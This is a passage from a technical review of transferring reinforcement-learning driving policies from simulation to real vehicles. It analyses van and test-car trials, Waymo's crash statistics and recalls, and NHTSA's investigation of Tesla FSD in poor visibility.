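They also changed the policy's output. In CARLA, a policy usually controls steering and throttle directly, but the same throttle setting moves a heavy van differently from a simulated car. The new policy outputs a path curvature and a desired speed, which conventional controllers convert into steering, throttle and brake commands for the particular vehicle. Calibrating the controllers takes about 30 minutes. Changing the input and output at the same time made training unstable, so they first trained the policy to produce the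 new output and then introduced the imperfect maps.

On the van, Huang and colleagues compared two policies with different training rewards. Both rewards came from vision-language models, neural networks trained on images and text together. VLM-RL's reward compares a single image with descriptions such as "clear road" and "collision". DriveVLM-RL's reward adds an assessment of several successive images when a detector notices a possible hazard. Each policy made 20 attempts at each task, and an attempt succeeded if the van finished in reasonable time without intervention:

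| Task | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Responding to a stop sign, sometimes with pedestrians nearby | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene 4 times with DriveVLM-RL and 16 times with VLM-RL. The differences in the second and third tasks are too large to be chance, but the difference in car following could be. Both policies used the same camera processing, controllers and safety layer, so the experiment compares two rewards and does not show how much any of the shared components contributed. DriveVLM-RL still needed help in a fifth of its 20 attempts at the stop sign, and with so few attempts its true rate could be from about 8% to 42%.

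The speed limit made the tasks much easier. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 1.4 m from 15 km/h, compared with 16 m from 50 km/h. The camera map reaches at most about 20 m ahead. With the same braking and a reaction time of half a second, the van could stop within that distance from at most 46 km/h, and only if it recognised the obstacle at the edge of the map.

### What stopped the van?

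It is also unclear how much of the careful behaviour came from the policy. Before the road trials, Huang and colleagues replayed camera recordings and noted the speed that DriveVLM-RL requested. A hazard at the stop sign lowered the requested speed only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h. If the policy had requested the same speeds on the road, both would have exceeded the 15 km/h limit, and the van would have carried on at the same speed. The researchers note that replayed images only approximate real driving, because the policy's actions do not change the images it receives next. The van did stop in most of the road trials, which the replay gave little reason to expect.

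The safety layer could partly explain the stops. In the paper's main text, it brakes for invalid commands, lost camera images, or a van outside its permitted area. The program outline in the appendix adds emergency braking when an obstacle comes within a set distance. If this rule was active, a simple filter may have caused some of the stops. Repeating the trials with the rule switched off and the safety driver ready would show whether it did.

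During the trials, the vision-language model only calculated reward values for later analysis and did not influence the controls. The paper's case studies add to the confusion by crediting it with making the van slow down for a pedestrian. Any such caution must have come from training.

### Fewer collisions over shorter drives

Simulations allowed Huang and colleagues to examine the transfer in stages. They included a third policy, ChatScene-SAC, with a hand-written reward for smooth driving. Toward the end of each training stage, its results were:

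| Stage | Collision rate | Average distance | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.85 | 320 m | 11.3 |
| New output, perfect map | 0.65 | 151 m | 16.3 |
| New output, camera map | 0.33 | 72 m | 25.7 |

The collision rate fell by more than half, but the number of collisions per kilometre more than doubled. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower rate largely to shorter, more cautious episodes rather than to better avoidance of danger. A drive that ends early for another reason leaves less time for a crash. In the final tests on separate routes, 12 of ChatScene-SAC's 30 drives ended in a collision, and another 12 ended because the car ran a red light.

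The reported collisions per kilometre are higher than the collision rate divided by the average distance, which gives 2.7 for the original policy and 4.6 for the final one. The reported figures must therefore be averages that give short drives more weight. Both calculations show an increase. DriveVLM-RL, the better policy on the van, followed the same pattern. Its collision rate barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.30, but its average distance fell from 236 m to 86 m.

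The simulations also compare performance with and without the adaptation, which the road trials do not. On ten test routes, the original DriveVLM-RL policy completed 57% with its perfect map and 20% with the camera map. The adapted policy completed 27% with the camera map, a gain of 7 percentage points. Collisions averaged 0.30 per route with the adaptation and 0.20 without it, but the samples are too small to establish a difference in either direction. In four simulated towns that the policy had not trained in, success fell to between 0 and 10%, with or without the adaptation.

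Each road task was short, slow and simple, while the simulated routes had traffic lights and dense traffic with cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. The higher success rates on the van therefore do not mean that the policy drove better in reality than in simulation. Huang and colleagues call the road trials a proof of concept.

A theorem in the paper promises that the real return will be no lower than the simulated one minus three penalties, for errors in labelling images, errors in following commands, and differences between simulated and real observations. The last penalty is

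$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two kinds of observation. As with the earlier bounds for false readings and hostile traffic, the penalty is very large. At the study's discount factor of 0.98, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.02.

That would require camera maps from the simulator and the real street to be almost indistinguishable, and the paper does not measure how much they differ. It does compare the simulated camera maps with the perfect ones. The road areas overlapped by 35%, and vehicles and pedestrians by less than 1%, because the projection put them in slightly wrong places. Training on these flawed maps teaches the policy to handle typical errors, but not the worst ones, which IGCARL's adversary is meant to prepare a policy for.

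### Following a virtual car

Steering, tyres and brakes cause a different transfer problem from cameras, and Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) dealt with them separately in a test at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a learned policy drives a virtual car with very simple physics, and the real car follows the virtual one.

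They first trained a policy to follow a path at a target speed, then trained a second network to predict the next four seconds of that policy's driving. A conventional steering controller keeps the real car on the predicted path. Its acceleration is

$$a=a_{\mathrm{virtual}}+1.5\,\Delta s+1.0\,\Delta v,$$

where $\Delta s$ is how far the real car is behind its reference point and $\Delta v$ is how much slower it is. If it is 20 cm behind and 0.1 m/s too slow, it accelerates 0.4 m/s² harder than the virtual car.

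The reference point trails the virtual car by one 0.1-second step, which is 1.1 m at 11 m/s. The virtual car waits for one step if the real car falls more than about two steps behind, and takes two steps at once if the real car overtakes it. The policy never has to learn how the real tyres and engine respond, because the feedback corrects the differences between the two cars.

The researchers drove their test car, MuCAR-4, around a closed 1.9 km route at up to 11 m/s (40 km/h). Its average deviation from the virtual car's trajectory was 2.9 cm sideways and 6.8 cm lengthwise, with maximums of 18.5 cm and 50 cm just after the start. These errors do not measure distance from the intended path, so if the virtual car had cut a corner, the real car could have copied it with no measured error. The study does not evaluate how well the learned policy itself drove.

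Steinecker and colleagues consider their method robust to changes in tyres, road friction and weather. Feedback should correct small changes, but the tests used a single paved route and did not include any of them. Steinecker and colleagues also acknowledge that the alignment may fail if the real car behaves very differently, for example when it drifts. The tests had no other traffic. In traffic, the policy would plan from a position 1 or 2 m ahead of the real car, and any safety margin would have to include this gap.

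Earlier researchers instead tried to make training more like driving the real vehicle. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a lane-following policy directly on a car in 2019, which avoids the simulator but limits training to what is safe and quick enough to practise on a road. Maramotti and colleagues trained an additional model of the car's response in 2022, and Voogd and colleagues used a detailed digital copy of the vehicle in 2023. The Munich approach needs less knowledge of the car than these methods. So does the approach used on the van in Madison, where the policy also chose a path and a speed and left the pedals to a conventional controller.

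### Robust training is missing from the road tests

The tests on full-size vehicles used these methods:

| Vehicle | Learned policy | Adversarial training or robust MDP | Safety filter | Compared on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars, Nashville | Yes | No | Factory cruise control, no proof | Several controllers over five days |
| Experimental car, Beijing | Yes | No, but a pessimistic estimate of the policy's value | Default planner takes over | Default planner |
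| Heavy truck | No | No | Barrier function | Ordinary and robust filter |
| Electric van, Madison | Yes | No | Fixed rules, no proof | Two training rewards |
| MuCAR-4, Munich | Yes | No | None described | Nothing |

None of them put an adversarially trained policy or the solution of a robust MDP among ordinary traffic. Other overviews are consistent with this. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) briefly reviews field experiments and names only one adversarially trained driving policy, which Chalaki and colleagues ran on model cars in Delaware. Steinecker and colleagues write that attempts to transfer policies to real vehicles have mostly relied on better simulators, domain randomisation or models of the vehicle's response.

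A policy trained against an adversary may have driven on a road even though these sources contain no published example. Neither overview is exhaustive, both concentrate on particular kinds of experiment, and a company may have trained such a policy without publishing the work.

Only the truck experiment in the table changed a robustness method while keeping the vehicle the same. A similar experiment with a learned policy would need far more driving than the van did. If robust training cut the share of attempts that require intervention from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 attempts with each version of the policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is ten times as many as each policy made per task in Madison.

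## What commercial driverless fleets can and cannot show

The van in Madison made 120 attempts at short tasks, whereas cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes this mileage with its crash rates, and the record is long enough to compare injuries with those in human driving. Before treating it as evidence for adversarial training, robust planning or safety filters, however, outsiders would need to know which of these the cars use and what difference each one makes.

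### What runs in the car

Two company posts, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), describe four main components:

| Component | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | In the car | Combines camera, lidar and radar data and proposes trajectories |
| Validation layer | In the car | Checks every proposed trajectory |
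| Simulator | Off the car | Generates traffic scenes for training and testing |
| Critic | Off the car | Finds poor driving in road and simulator records |

The validation layer resembles a safety filter. It checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" against plans that break a limit or risk a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said it is needed because "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

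But the layer is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning. Neither post describes the conditions the layer checks, the sensor error it allows for, or what the car does when a trajectory fails the check. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of the guarantees for barrier functions or backup manoeuvres would apply to it. Mobileye has at least published its formula for the RSS distance, so anyone can calculate the gap it requires.

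Waymo uses its simulator to train the driver on rare events. Waymo (2026) presents a version that generates artificial camera and lidar data and lets engineers change the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users. Examples include a vehicle driving the wrong way and a tornado. The driver learns in simulation by reinforcement learning, with feedback from the critic. Whether this counts as adversarial training depends on how Waymo chooses the scenes. None of the three posts describes a search for traffic that makes the current policy fail, as in ADV-0, or a planner that maximises its worst-case return, though Waymo may use either without having published it.

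In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Raquel Urtasun, founder of Waabi, another developer, reports a "realism score" of 99.7% for how closely a vehicle's driving in the company's simulator matches its driving on the road. Waabi used its own test, and a high average score is weak evidence of realism in rare events, which contribute almost nothing to the average.

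Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone. Some of what outsiders know about its safety checks comes from an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. The cars have a program meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver, but it monitors the sensors rather than the car's actions.

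### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages. The intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals for Waymo's count and treat the human rate as known:

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
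| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower.

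The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, and a car has less control over being hit from behind than over its own left turn.

Waymo carried out this comparison itself, although the crash reports behind it are public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, analysed an earlier period of about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower than that of human drivers. This figure is based on 64 crashes, which gives an interval of roughly 59 to 75%, again treating the human rate as exact.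 The researchers had to judge which of the many minor contacts that companies report would have led to a police report. IIHS also has some connection to Waymo, whose page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Still, the institute's separate analysis also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, using a different definition of a crash.

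### One number for the whole system

The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that Waymo does differently from a human driver. Its cars have three kinds of sensor and detailed maps, and staff can assist them remotely. They drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Excellent sensors and cautious driving could also make up for a less capable policy, so the crash rate alone does not measure how good the policy is.

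A company can improve its fleet's safety record by changing where and when the cars drive, without changing the driving policy. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that, as an interim remedy for all 3,791 vehicles, the company restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This makes a repeat less likely without teaching the cars to stop for deep water.

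Rare outcomes limit the record further. If deaths occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate,

$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that it is no worse than a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109). If one death occurs, the fleet must drive about 435 million miles in total.

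Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly reach the first figure. But its table counts deaths and serious injuries in a single row, so readers cannot tell from the three crashes in that row whether the condition holds. Even passing the test would show only that the fleet's rate is no worse than the human rate chosen for comparison. A national rate includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for city streets.

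Crediting a single method would require two versions of the software that differ only in that method. The company would assign them at random to otherwise identical cars, on the same streets and in the same weeks, with the same remote assistance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the crash rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, each group would have to drive about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}$$

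miles. If a new training method halved Waymo's injury crashes from 0.67 to 0.335 per million miles, each group would need 70 million miles. For a reduction of 20%, each would need about 530 million. The fleet's total grew by roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so at that pace the first comparison would take about eight months and the second about five years. For serious injuries, even a halving would require more than 4 billion miles per group.

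A company could estimate the effect of its validation layer by recording every trajectory that the layer rejects and simulating what would have followed. This would need far fewer miles than removing the layer from half of its cars, which no company would do, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react.

### A school bus that seemed to be waiting

In the United States, drivers must generally stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The software could treat a car waiting for the bus as blocking the bus or another priority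 vehicle, and move the car to clear the path. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

A failure like this would break the central assumption of a robust MDP, that the uncertainty set contains the true behaviour. Suppose a prediction network gives a probability of 3% that the bus is still loading children, and the designer allows for up to 8%. If the bus is still loading, even the worst case in the set is far too optimistic. A larger margin would help only if it included the opposite prediction.

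A safety filter that checks only distances would not have helped either. If the road beside the bus is clear, a barrier function based on gaps stays positive while the car breaks the law. The filter would need a separate rule that keeps the car stopped while the stop arm is out. Waymo says its validation layer checks traffic laws, but the recall report does not mention that layer. The layer may have lacked this rule or relied on the same mistaken prediction as the driving model.

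Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one of 19 violations recorded by the Austin school district, a car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

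### Construction zones and conflicting dangers

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven others in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

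Each cause would break a different assumption of a safety filter. A filter cannot keep a car out of a zone it does not recognise, because the zone is not in its set of unsafe states. If it does recognise the zone, it still needs a command that satisfies every constraint at once. When staying in the lane means hitting debris and leaving it means crossing the cones, no such command exists, and a filter with slack variables violates whichever constraint has the lower penalty. The penalties encode the designer's priorities, so the filter applies those priorities even if they are wrong. Adversarial training has the same weakness, because a policy trained on a reward with the wrong priorities learns those priorities.

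The remedy combined new software with operational changes, including more remote assistance for a car that enters such a zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company suspended freeway service nationwide. It then filed another recall, over closed freeway lanes, while still working on the remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet.

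Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents or from the school-bus behaviour covered by the 2025 recall. A fleet can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly enter situations where a crash could be severe. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the favourable comparison would be little evidence about driving there.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

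Tesla's FSD requires a supervising driver, so its record does not belong with those of driverless fleets, but it provides the clearest recent case of a sensing problem. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system either failed to detect that glare or airborne dust had impaired its cameras or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

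Neither a limit ε on false readings nor a filter's error margin covers a vehicle that the car fails to detect, so even a filter proven correct would let the car continue towards it at full speed.

A late warning leaves the driver little time to brake. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 m before braking. If the warning comes 60 m from a stationary car, only 15 m remain, and braking at 6 m/s² reduces the impact speed only to about 27 m/s. Automatic braking at the same rate from the moment of the warning would reduce it to about 13 m/s, but only if the system had detected the stationary car.

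Tesla developed an update to the detection program that, by the company's own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. Similar gaps would undermine a statistical error bound, because the method can learn only from recorded failures.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation that does not yet establish a defect. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how far the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, how accurately it measures relative speed in each, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility. An engineer would need these figures to choose an error bound for a filter or a safe speed for the conditions.

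A car with working sensors can also make mistakes when something important is blocked from view. The second of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision at an intersection under manual traffic control. The Straits Times reports that the car had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. In an MDP, the present state would have to include the officer's earlier hand signal. The left-turn policies of Fan and Wei's group have no memory, so they would lose the signal once the officer was out of view.
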